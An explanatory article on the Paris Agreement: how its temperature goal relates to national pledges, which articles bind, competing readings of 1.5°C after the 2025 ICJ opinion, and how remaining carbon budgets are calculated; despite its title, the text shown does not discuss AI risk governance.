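# The Paris Agreement's temperature goal and nationally determined contributions, and whether AI risk could be governed the same way

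## How the Paris Agreement joins a global goal to national pledges

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* is an international treaty on climate change. Governments adopted it in Paris on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Article 2.1(a) sets the goal of keeping global warming since pre-industrial times "well below 2 °C" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. This goal applies to the world as a whole, but the treaty relies on each country to write its own plan for cutting greenhouse gas emissions to meet it.

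The parties to the Paris Agreement are the states that have joined it and the European Union. Every five years, each party submits a climate plan with a target it has chosen, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), or "pledge" for short. Other governments and experts then examine progress, but nobody can penalise a party for setting a weak target or missing one. This arrangement is usually called pledge and review, and it is easiest to understand as a reaction to an earlier treaty that took the opposite approach.

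### Kyoto and Copenhagen

The Paris Agreement's parent treaty is the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), an abbreviation also used for the treaty's secretariat. The Convention set up an annual meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP). It also established the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all countries share responsibility for the climate, but not equally, because they differ in how much they have emitted and how much they are able to do. The Convention's emissions target for developed countries was a non-binding aim.

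The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging a 5% cut from 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries had no binding targets because, according to UNFCCC's archived *Kyoto Protocol* page, developed countries were principally responsible for the high level of emissions. Article 3.1 of the *Kyoto Protocol* required the countries with targets to "ensure" that their emissions did not exceed their assigned amounts, which lawyers call an obligation of result. A country that exceeded its amount would be in breach even if it had passed all the right laws, and Kyoto's compliance system could impose sanctions.

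When the Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005, the countries with targets produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions, according to the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016). The United States never ratified it, and UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* records Russia's refusal to take a target for the second period. Critics and defenders of the protocol disagree about whether its binding form was to blame, as Jacob Werksman, a lead negotiator for the EU, explains in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020). Critics held that Kyoto had deterred countries from taking part and then did nothing when members missed their targets or left. Defenders answered that the United States and other big economies were unwilling to act on climate change, and that no legal form would have changed that.

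At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments came close to reversing the Kyoto design. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) names a limit of 2°C and ends with two blank tables, to be filled in by 31 January 2010. The first asked industrialised countries for a percentage cut for 2020 and a base year. The second, for developing countries, had a single column headed "Actions". The conference took note of the Accord but did not adopt it, which left it uncertain how the Accord could operate, as Third World Network's *Draft TWN Analysis on the Copenhagen Accord* (2010) pointed out. Countries sent in pledges anyway, and a year later in Cancún the parties wrote the arrangement into formal but non-binding decisions. Bodansky writes that arguably far fewer countries would have come forward if the pledges had been binding.

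The Paris Agreement puts the Copenhagen Accord's arrangement into a treaty. Like the Accord, it has a temperature goal but doesn't set each country's emissions limit. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set national limits without a temperature goal.

### How the negotiators arrived at a treaty without binding targets

Serious talks on the new agreement began at Durban in 2011, with a mandate to produce "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky calls the wording deliberately obscure. The EU could read it as promising a treaty, while India could read it as allowing something less.

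Werksman sorts the governments into three camps. India and other large developing economies had never had binding targets and did not want any that might hold back their development. The EU wanted its competitors to meet the standards it had met under Kyoto, and small island states wanted the strongest possible text because their survival was at stake. In the United States, the Obama administration wanted to join but had no hope of winning consent from a Republican Senate, so it needed an agreement that a president could accept alone. Negotiators came to understand that such an agreement had to fall within the president's foreign policy powers, add no obligations beyond those needed to carry out the 1992 Convention (which the Senate had approved), and fit existing legislation. A binding emissions target would probably have failed this test because Congress might have had to pass new laws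 to meet the target. The United States also could not accept a stricter standard for itself than for China.

Negotiators weakened the wording on pledges in stages. At Warsaw in 2013, the parties replaced "commitments" with "contributions", a word they chose, according to Werksman, because it was devoid of meaning. In Paris, the EU stopped seeking a duty to achieve pledges and asked for a duty to implement them. This is an obligation of conduct, under which a country must make the effort but is not responsible for the outcome. The United States also rejected that duty, though it backed the EU on strong duties to submit pledges and report on them. In the final session, the Americans found that a sentence on developed countries' targets read "shall" where an earlier draft had "should". The French presidency took the blame for a clerical error, the secretariat restored "should", and the conference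 adopted the agreement by acclamation.

### Which articles bind, and whom

A single verb could delay a treaty because of a distinction central to Bodansky's analysis. The Paris Agreement as a whole is legally binding, because it is a treaty under international law, but not every provision in it creates an obligation. Whether a provision does depends on its verb and subject. "Shall" generally creates a duty, "should" a recommendation, and "will", "are to" or "aim" an expectation or a shared purpose. "Each Party" refers to individual countries, whereas "Parties" alone may refer only to all of them together. The main articles are classified below on this basis, in the order the system uses them.

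| Article | Content | Subject and verb | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1(a) | The temperature goal | The agreement "aims" | No: a shared purpose |
| 3 | Ambitious efforts, growing over time | All parties "are to" | No: an expectation |
| 4.2, first sentence | Prepare, communicate and maintain successive NDCs | Each party "shall" | Yes, to a procedure |
| 4.2, second sentence | Pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the NDC's objectives | Parties "shall" | Yes, to conduct at most |
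| 4.3 | Each NDC goes beyond the last and reflects the "highest possible ambition" | Each party's NDC "will" | By its verb, an expectation |
| 4.4 | Economy-wide absolute cuts | Developed country parties "should" | No: a recommendation |
| 4.9 | A new NDC every five years | Each party "shall" | Yes, to a procedure |
| 13.7 | An emissions inventory and information to track the NDC | Each party "shall" | Yes, to a procedure |
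| 14 | The global stocktake | The parties' conference "shall" | Yes, but it binds the conference |
| 15 | The compliance committee | The committee "shall" | Yes, but it binds the committee |

The second sentence of Article 4.2 is as near as the text comes to a duty to deliver. Bodansky gives four reasons why it falls short of one. Parties need only "pursue" measures. The 1992 Convention used "aim" in a similar clause, and hardly anyone took that clause to be binding. The subject is the plural "Parties". And the aim is to achieve the "objectives" of the pledges, whatever that might mean, and not their specific content. (The International Court of Justice has since read the duties around pledges more strictly.)

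Article 4.3 contains what is known as the ratchet, the expectation that each new pledge will go beyond the one before. Its legal status is not entirely clear. Bodansky lists progression among the agreement's procedural obligations, as part of the duty to submit a pledge every five years, but by his own test the article's verb, "will", marks an expectation. The agreement also provides no yardstick for progression, because it does not define a party's "highest possible ambition" as a quantity.

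The treaty is firmest on reporting, under Article 13. The decision that accompanied the agreement requires all parties except the least developed countries and small island states to report at least every two years. Technical experts review each report and identify areas for improvement. The party then takes part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", which is essentially questions from other governments. All of this must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Under Article 14, the parties' conference assesses collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. The stocktake's outcome "shall inform" the next pledges, but in a "nationally determined manner". Article 15 creates a compliance committee that is "expert-based and facilitative" and cannot impose sanctions of the kind the Kyoto Protocol provided.

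Werksman rates the reporting and review system among the most robust in any international environmental agreement. It was also the substitute that both the United States and the European Union could accept. The system could plausibly make the agreement work by exposing a country's failures, which would hurt its reputation somewhat and give its domestic critics evidence to use. Bodansky notes that empirical studies have not settled how much legal bindingness affects what states do.

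### The missing link

The Paris Agreement does not divide its global goal into a share for each party. Article 2 sets the goal as a global temperature, and Article 4.1 adds a global path, with emissions peaking as soon as possible and a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The text then moves to what each party will submit. Article 2.2 requires the agreement to reflect equity and common but differentiated responsibilities, but gives no formula for either. The treaty mentions an emission level "allocated to each Party" only in Articles 4.16 to 4.18, which cover groups such as the EU that have agreed to act jointly and have divided the effort among themselves.

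Later decisions have specified the global goal more exactly, but not each country's share of it. UNFCCC (2025), the text from the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, puts the emissions cuts needed for 1.5°C at 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, from 2019 levels. If a country with a quarter of the world's emissions pledged a 20% cut for 2035, the others would have to cut by about 73% on average to reach 60% overall. No article obliges the first country to do more or specifies which of the others should make up the difference. This example also takes the target as given, although lawyers and scientists disagree about exactly what Article 2 calls for.

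Governments accepted the gap in order to get every country to join. They had failed for two decades to agree on how much each should cut, so the Paris Agreement lets each party decide for itself what counts as a fair contribution. Nearly all of them joined. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* counts 194 parties as of 27 January 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists only Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States as outside the agreement. For many parties, an NDC was their first greenhouse gas target of any kind.

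The American absence counts against the bargain, because negotiators softened the text's legal obligations largely to accommodate American law. A president can join the agreement without Congress, and a successor can leave it the same way. Barack Obama took the United States in by executive action in 2016, and Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records, and a second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

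The argument over shares moved into the review stage, where it comes back at every stocktake. According to *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026), when the latest stocktake opened in November 2026, governments agreed that the world was off track but disagreed over who should pay.

### One full cycle, 2023 to 2030

The stocktake and the pledges follow separate five-year cycles, timed so that each stocktake ends a little over a year before the next pledges are due. The decision that accompanied the agreement asks countries to submit their pledges nine to twelve months before the relevant COP.

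- December 2023: the first global stocktake ends at COP28 in Dubai, with the finding that the parties are collectively off course.
- 10 February 2025: new pledges are due, with an end date of 2035.
- September 2025: the deadline has in practice slipped to this month, as C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025) notes.
- 18 November 2026: the second stocktake opens at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey.
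- 31 December 2026: the next two-yearly progress reports are due.
- 28 February 2027: written submissions to the stocktake close.
- June 2027: the technical assessment begins.
- November 2028: the second stocktake ends at COP33.
- Around February 2030, if that year's COP falls in November: the next pledges are due.

UNFCCC's *The second global stocktake* gives the stocktake dates from 2026 onward. Pledges made in 2030 should run to 2040. At COP26, the campaign coalition Climate Action Network set out that pattern as a firm rule in *Uncommon time frames* (2021). The parties adopted the pattern but only encouraged one another to follow it.

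Most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, even though on Bodansky's reading it has legal force, because Article 4.9 requires parties to submit "in accordance with" the decision that contains it. Thirteen of 195 parties met the deadline, according to C2ES's *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025), and the treaty has no penalty for missing it. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted, according to a COP31 draft decision that was never adopted, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). About thirty parties therefore still had no new pledge 21 months after the deadline. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) reports that the conference also failed to agree on guidance about what features an NDC should have, so the item goes on to the next session's agenda.

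## Reading the temperature goal in Article 2

Article 2.1(a) uses different verbs for its two temperatures, "holding" warming to well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. It doesn't specify a date, a probability or a method of measurement. Anyone comparing pledges with the goal has to choose these, and some of the choices differ by decades' worth of emissions. Scientists largely agree on how to measure warming, but scientists and lawyers still disagree about what probability to require, whether the goal allows temporary breaches and which temperature takes priority.

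### The choices the text leaves open

The legal scholar Foster notes in *Implications for continued fossil fuel exploration, exploitation, export and consumption* (2025) that 2024 was the first single year above 1.5°C. But natural variation pushes individual years above or below the trend, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that long-term warming will not pass 1.5°C until around 2030.

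Three climate scientists, Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare, argue for using the long-term figure in *Getting it right matters* (2017). The 1992 Convention defines climate change as change due to human activity, in addition to natural variability. Scientists who assess climate risks usually use 20- to 30-year averages, as did the 2013–2015 UN review that considered strengthening the old 2°C goal.

Rogelj and colleagues also calculated how much less CO2 people could emit if the 1.5°C limit applied to individual years. In 24 climate models, about two years in three fell within 0.1°C of the 21-year average. A world that settled at 1.5°C would therefore exceed 1.5°C in half of all years. If only one year in twenty were allowed to exceed it, long-term warming would have to stop at 1.31°C, and people could emit about 420 billion tonnes less CO2. If no year were allowed to exceed it, warming would have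 to stop at about 1°C. That would halve the total emissions allowed since 1870, to an amount the world had already exceeded by 2017.

The agreement measures warming from "pre-industrial" levels but gives no dates for that period. The UN review used the average for 1850–1900. A cooler baseline would make today's warming look larger and leave less room under any limit. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares pledges with the goal every year, uses the rule of thumb that five more years of emissions at the current level add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the UNEP summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Shifting the baseline by 0.1°C would therefore change the room left under a limit by about five years of current emissions.

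Choosing the odds is harder, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. UNEP estimates that the lowest peak still achievable is 1.7–1.8°C, with a 66% chance of staying within it. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) gives about 1.7°C for the lowest peak in the updated scenarios, with a 50% likelihood. Much of the difference between the two figures may come from the lower likelihood used in the second.

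There is no agreed number for "well below" 2°C. UNEP models one scenario that peaks at 1.9°C and another that peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, both with a 66% chance. Between 2025 and 2035, global emissions would have to fall by 24% in the warmer scenario and 45% in the cooler one, a difference of about a fifth of today's emissions. Part of that difference arises because the cooler scenario also requires warming to return to 1.5°C by 2100, but a government that counts 1.9°C as "well below" 2°C would still face much smaller cuts by 2035.

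Article 2 neither permits nor forbids overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds a limit before falling back below it. For years the usual benchmark was 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot", which meant a temporary excess of less than 0.1°C, and the parties used the same phrase in their 2023 stocktake decision. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that no pathway meeting that benchmark remained. Anyone who reads 1.5°C as a limit that must never be exceeded must now conclude that the world is about to fail, while a reader who allows overshoot has to decide how high warming may peak and how soon it must come back down.

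### Which temperature comes first

The wording most naturally supports ranking the 2°C limit above the 1.5°C one, because "holding" describes a result and "pursuing efforts" an attempt. The Oxford legal scholar Rajamani writes in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations in the Paris Agreement* (2026) that a plain reading makes "well below 2°C" the agreed goal and 1.5°C the "reach goal". On this view, a pathway that levels off at 1.8°C could satisfy the treaty if governments had honestly tried to do better.

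Rogelj and colleagues instead treat the whole of Article 2.1(a) as one long-term goal that includes both temperatures, so a pathway must satisfy both parts. A pathway that levels off at 1.9°C fails because it involves no real effort to reach 1.5°C. One that peaks at 2.1°C and returns to 1.5°C in 2100 also fails, because its peak exceeds the upper limit. This reading gives every word of the article a purpose, but someone still has to supply the numbers.

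In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal. The case began as a student-led campaign, which Vanuatu and a core group of other states took up, according to Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025). In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law obliges states to do about climate change. A record number of states and international organisations took part in the proceedings over the next two years, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). An advisory opinion does not bind states in its own right, but other courts give it considerable weight.

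The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) sets out the reasoning on 1.5°C in a single paragraph, number 224. The Court accepted that the treaty presents well below 2°C as the goal and 1.5°C as "an additional effort", but it also considered two later decisions by the parties. At Glasgow in 2021, they resolved "to pursue efforts" to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in the 2023 stocktake decision they encouraged one another to set targets "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning. The Court held that the two decisions were such agreements and that 1.5°C was now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". It added that this fitted the treaty's requirement that action be based on the best available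 science.

Rajamani welcomes the result but finds the argument thin. The judges never examined whether governments had agreed to drop the 2°C part of the goal or only to take 1.5°C more seriously. Both decisions reaffirm the full range. So does the main decision from Belém, which the parties adopted in November 2025, four months after the opinion, and which does not mention the opinion. These decisions do mention 1.5°C more often, up from four times in 2021 to thirteen in 2025, but always alongside the original wording.

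She thinks the Court could have used stronger arguments. In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, found discernible differences in impacts between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and Article 2 itself justifies the goal by the risks it would reduce. Judge Tladi made a similar argument in a separate declaration, saying that in light of current science, treating "well below 2°C" as the main target would undermine the treaty's purpose.

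Rajamani's criticism seems right as far as the text goes, since even the Glasgow decision keeps the treaty's weaker verb. The opinion is also not quite consistent. Calling 1.5°C the "primary" goal leaves room for a secondary one, but in paragraph 242 the judges describe the treaty's purpose as holding warming "to below 1.5°C", wording that the treaty does not contain. A Just Security article, whose author took part in the case for a conservation organisation, interprets the opinion as replacing the 2°C threshold altogether.

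Article 2 does not make any one country responsible for the world's temperature, so warming above 1.5°C would not by itself put Japan or Brazil in breach of it. The Court described the goal as addressed "to all parties as a whole", which broadly fits Bodansky's view of it as a shared purpose, although the judges used the word "obligations". In the negotiations that Werksman describes, governments refused even a duty to achieve their own pledges, so they are unlikely to have accepted individual liability for the world's combined emissions.

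The goal affects individual countries indirectly. The Court used it as context for interpreting the duties in Article 4, including those on the content of pledges. National judges have gone further. In January 2026, the Hague District Court ruled for Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island. It found that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its policy was not an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it cited the opinion in choosing that standard. A Brazilian federal court applied the same standard to the licensing of coal plants, though a higher court has overturned its decision. The opinion has had little effect inside the UN system. Rajamani found references to it only in the recent pledges of small island states, and concludes that oversight and review still leave countries largely to decide for themselves.

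### Two benchmarks from 2026

The old "no or limited overshoot" pathways are gone, so two of the main organisations that assess pledges had to say what now counts as meeting the goal, and they gave different answers.

| | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak warming | 1.7–1.8°C, with a 66% chance | Around 1.7°C, in the 2040s |
| Warming in 2100 | 1.5°C or lower, with about a 50% chance | Below 1.5°C, ideally 1.2–1.3°C, and still falling |
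| Net zero CO2 | 2050 (range 2046–2058) | By mid-century |
| Label | "Lowest possible" 1.5°C overshoot scenario | "Paris-aligned pathways" |

The two peaks are close, and the difference between them may be smaller than it appears. The Tracker's summary gives no probability for its 1.7°C figure. If it is a central estimate, like JPI Climate's, the two organisations could be describing nearly the same warming over the next three decades. They disagree mainly about the end of the century.

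UNEP calls its scenario "still aligned" with the Paris temperature goal, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. That holds only if "well below 2°C" allows a peak of 1.8°C and "pursuing efforts" allows a plan with an even chance of failing to return to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP asks for better odds of limiting the peak than of returning to 1.5°C. This is close to the plain reading of Article 2, which sets a firm upper limit and a softer lower one, but the scenario also reflects what modellers still consider feasible. They ruled out pathways that required building power plants implausibly fast or using too much land for bioenergy.

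Climate Action Tracker's reading is closer to the Court's. It treats 1.5°C as a limit that still applies after warming exceeds it, and calls for warming to be brought back to "well below 1.5°C" by 2100, although the treaty uses "well below" only for 2°C. This stricter standard probably comes partly from Article 4.1, which calls for a balance between emissions and removals. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* explains an earlier benchmark that already combined that article with Article 2.1. A central estimate of 1.2–1.3°C would also give much better than even odds of being below 1.5°C.

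Rogelj, Schleussner and Hare, who read Article 2.1(a) as a single goal, have links to both benchmarks between them. Rogelj contributed to UNEP's report. Schleussner and Hare wrote the 2017 paper while at Climate Analytics, a research institute that helps to run the Tracker. Climate Analytics (2025) argued that overshoot gives no reason to change the Paris goals and that the limit still stands "legally, morally and politically". Agreeing that Article 2.1(a) is one goal has evidently not settled what the goal requires in 2100.

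### Can a goal that allows a return ever fail?

In September 2026, UNEP published a separate report on overshoot. Health Policy Watch's headline, *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* (2026), presented the outcome as final. But PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* (2026) reported that UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, insisted that 1.5°C "is still the goal" and that the world would now have to approach it from above.

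A sceptic could object that allowing a later return to 1.5°C makes failure impossible to declare. At any point this century, a government could reply that the return is still to come. Even 2100 wouldn't be a binding deadline, since that date comes from the modellers and not from Article 2. Rajamani sees a similar appeal for states in keeping the full range from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C, which she calls a safety net for those that fear the political consequences of frustrating the treaty's purpose.

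Some evidence already supports the objection. Rogelj (2026) pointed out that the gap between the pledges and UNEP's 1.5°C benchmark had shrunk since the previous year only because the benchmark's peak warming had risen from 1.6°C to 1.7–1.8°C. If modellers redraw the pathway each time the world falls behind, the gap can stay the same while the pathway allows more warming.

Still, a precise version of the goal can fail. The parties wrote "no or limited overshoot" into their 2023 decision, and within three years UNEP had declared it out of reach. By UNEP's rule of thumb, ten more years of emissions at the current level would add about 0.2°C, raising the lowest available peak to between 1.9 and 2.0°C, which few people would call "well below" 2°C. The promise to return to 1.5°C would also become less believable. UNEP's scenario already depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from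 the air this century, roughly eight years of current emissions, and UNEP calls the world's ability to do this uncertain.

The objection works against a promise only to return to 1.5°C one day. It is much weaker against the single-goal reading, which also limits peak warming, because that limit applies long before anyone can check whether temperatures have returned to 1.5°C. But the limit needs a number, a probability and a date that governments cannot revise afterwards, and the parties have never agreed on any of these. For now, UNEP's main chart of the emissions gap is a partial substitute, because it still shows last year's 1.5°C pathway beside the new one.

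## Turning the temperature limit into a carbon budget

Governments can't control the temperature directly, so to plan, they have to turn a limit on warming into a limit on emissions. For CO2 the conversion is fairly simple, because the warming it causes rises almost linearly with the total amount people have ever emitted. Each temperature limit therefore corresponds to a total quantity of CO2. Subtracting past emissions from that total leaves the remaining carbon budget, which is the net CO2 (emissions minus removals) that people can still emit while keeping warming below the limit with a given probability.

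### Why warming tracks total emissions

Over the past decade, the land and oceans took up 49% of human CO2 emissions, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Much of the rest will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so CO2 builds up. As the concentration rises, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted, leaving more in the air. These two effects roughly cancel, so a tonne emitted in 2040 should cause about as much warming as one emitted in 1990.

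A similar balance holds after emissions stop. The oceans warm slowly, and the surface keeps warming as they do. They also keep absorbing CO2, which cools the surface. In most climate models the temperature stays roughly level, so warming from CO2 ends at about the time net emissions reach zero.

Unlike CO2, methane fades after a few decades, as Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) explains. The warming it causes therefore depends mostly on recent emissions. A lifetime budget for methane would make little sense, and the carbon budget covers only CO2.

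Scientists call the slope of the line for CO2 the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). It is the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 0.45°C and a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C, where "likely" means the range has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

The slope gives a quick check on UNEP's rule of thumb that every five years of current emissions, or 200 billion tonnes, cause about 0.1°C of warming. Multiplying 200 by 0.45 and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.09°C. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from the research network that adds up the world's CO2 emissions every year, projects 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement and the rest from land-use changes such as deforestation. Five years at that rate would add 217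 billion tonnes and 0.098°C, which is even closer to UNEP's figure. The rule holds up as a central estimate, but across the likely range of TCRE, 200 billion tonnes could cause between 0.05 and 0.13°C of warming.

### The calculation for 1.5°C

The IPCC's method combines TCRE with four other quantities:

remaining budget = (limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − warming after CO2 emissions stop) ÷ TCRE − correction for Earth-system feedbacks

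The values below come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update of the IPCC's main numbers using the IPCC's methods.

| Term | Meaning | Value for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Highest acceptable warming above the 1850–1900 average | 1.5°C |
| Warming to date | Human-induced warming, averaged over 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
| Future non-CO2 warming | Further warming from methane, nitrous oxide, air pollution and other causes besides CO2 | 0.10°C |
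| Warming after CO2 emissions stop | Delayed warming from past CO2, known as the zero emissions commitment | 0°C as a central estimate |
| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 | 0.45°C |
| Earth-system feedbacks | Effects that the other terms miss, such as carbon from thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

The terms in the bracket leave 0.16°C for warming from future CO2. Dividing that by 0.45°C and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 360 billion tonnes.

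Most of that is already gone. The 1.24°C is a ten-year average, so it describes the middle of the decade, around the start of 2021, and people emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions and the 7 billion for feedbacks leaves a little under 140 billion tonnes at the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues publish a figure of 130 billion, and rounding in the inputs probably explains the difference.

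The same calculation gives budgets for higher temperature limits and for better odds of staying within a limit. Dividing each budget by the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026 shows how long it would last if emissions stayed at that level.

| Limit | Chance of staying below it | Budget from January 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 50% | 130 | 3.0 |
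| 1.5°C | 67% | 80 | 1.8 |
| 1.7°C | 50% | 500 | 11.5 |
| 1.7°C | 67% | 390 | 9.0 |
| 2°C | 50% | 1,050 | 24.2 |
| 2°C | 67% | 860 | 19.9 |

By December 2026, almost one of those years has passed, so less than a year remains of the budget for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The date a carbon budget runs out can differ from the date warming crosses the limit. At the current rate of emissions, the 50% budget for 1.5°C would run out around the start of 2029. But human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade, which puts the crossing around 2030. Forster and colleagues expect such a mismatch because past CO2 emissions may have delayed effects and other pollutants will keep adding to warming or reducing it.

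### What moves the budget

The central estimate for 1.5°C is so small that modest changes to the inputs can reduce it to zero. Each row of the table below shows the effect of changing one input. The rows on warming to date and delayed warming are hand calculations using the central TCRE, and the others use ranges from Forster and colleagues.

| Change to the 50% budget | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
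| No change | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| Warming to date is 0.1°C higher | −90 | 280 | 830 |
| CO2 causes 0.1°C more warming after emissions stop | −90 | 280 | 830 |
| Cuts in methane and other non-CO2 emissions go badly | −70 | 300 | 850 |
| Those cuts go very well | 330 | 700 | 1,250 |
| 67% chance instead of 50% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% chance instead of 50% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

A negative budget means the world has already emitted enough to pass the limit and would have to take CO2 out of the air to return to it.

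The estimate of human-caused warming to date, 1.24°C, has a likely range of 1.0–1.5°C because scientists can't observe human influence directly and have to separate it from natural variation. Observed warming over the same decade was 1.26°C. Using that figure in the formula instead would cut the 1.5°C budget by 44 billion tonnes, or a third.

Small revisions of this kind have already affected the published estimates. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, yet the estimated remaining budget for 1.5°C stayed at 130 billion tonnes. *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), from Climate Change Tracker, a website that presents the same data, says this happened because scientists' estimate of human-induced warming rose less than they had expected. A year's emissions cause only about 0.02°C of warming, so a revision of that size can cancel out their effect on the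 estimated budget.

Over a longer period, the effect of emissions on the budget is clearer. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the budget for an even chance of 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The estimate for the start of 2026 is 370 billion tonnes lower. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes in those six years. Most of the remaining fall came from new estimates of the effect of aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, some of which reflect sunlight and so hide part of the warming from greenhouse gases. As countries clean up their air, more of that hidden warming will appear. Forster and colleagues estimate that the aerosol revision cut the budget by about 100 billion tonnes.

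The assumption about methane matters even more. All the published budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world will cut methane emissions by about 50% and nitrous oxide by about 20%, while sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective aerosols, falls by about 80%. If the cuts in methane and nitrous oxide don't happen, every budget in the tables is too large. Three climate scientists at ETH Zurich, writing for Carbon Brief, calculated that warming would peak above 1.85°C if countries met the most ambitious of the existing net-zero targets but did nothing about methane. Only a few countries, including Japan, Mexico and South Korea, have set specific targets for methane.

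The probabilities reflect only uncertainty about TCRE, with the other inputs taken as correct. Putting the top of the IPCC's likely range for TCRE, 0.63°C, into the formula for 1.5°C gives about 34 billion tonnes, very near the published budget for an 83% chance. When Forster and colleagues add uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and feedbacks, the budgets for a high chance of meeting the lowest limits turn negative. A government that plans around the 67% budget for 1.5°C therefore has less than a two-in-three chance of success.

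Errors in counting emissions make little difference to the budget. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2026 scientists raised their figures for past fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because they now think cement reabsorbs less CO2 than they had assumed. Over the five years in the calculation, that comes to about 1.5 billion tonnes. Land-use emissions are much harder to measure. They were 4.1 billion tonnes in 2025, give or take 2.9 billion, but an error that large in every one of the five years would still shift the budget by only about 15 billion tonnes.

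### Whether so uncertain a number can guide policy

CSIRO describes the 1.5°C budget as "virtually exhausted", and there is a reasonable case for giving it up as a planning tool. Success or failure in cutting methane and the other non-CO2 pollutants could move the budget by 200 billion tonnes in either direction, which is more than the 130 billion left. Expert groups also disagree about its size. Global Carbon Project put the budget at 170 billion tonnes from January 2026, while Forster and colleagues put it at 130 billion for the same date. Global Carbon Project's November 2026 update still puts it at 150 billion. A government looking for a reason to delay could pick the larger figure, or point out that Forster and colleagues' figure was unchanged after a year of emissions.

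Budgets for higher temperature limits are much less sensitive to error. An error of 200 billion tonnes is 40% of the 1.7°C budget but 19% of the 2°C budget. The two groups' estimates from January 2026 are also closer together at higher limits. Global Carbon Project's figures of 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C are within about 5% and 1% of those from Forster and colleagues.

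This reply only partly holds, because uncertainty about TCRE doesn't shrink in the same way. The carbon budget is the warming left under a temperature limit divided by TCRE, so an error in TCRE has a larger effect on a larger budget. The estimates run from 690 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C to 1,800 billion for a 17% chance. Even with careful accounting, governments have to choose which odds they want. Once they have chosen, the budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C are steady enough to plan with.

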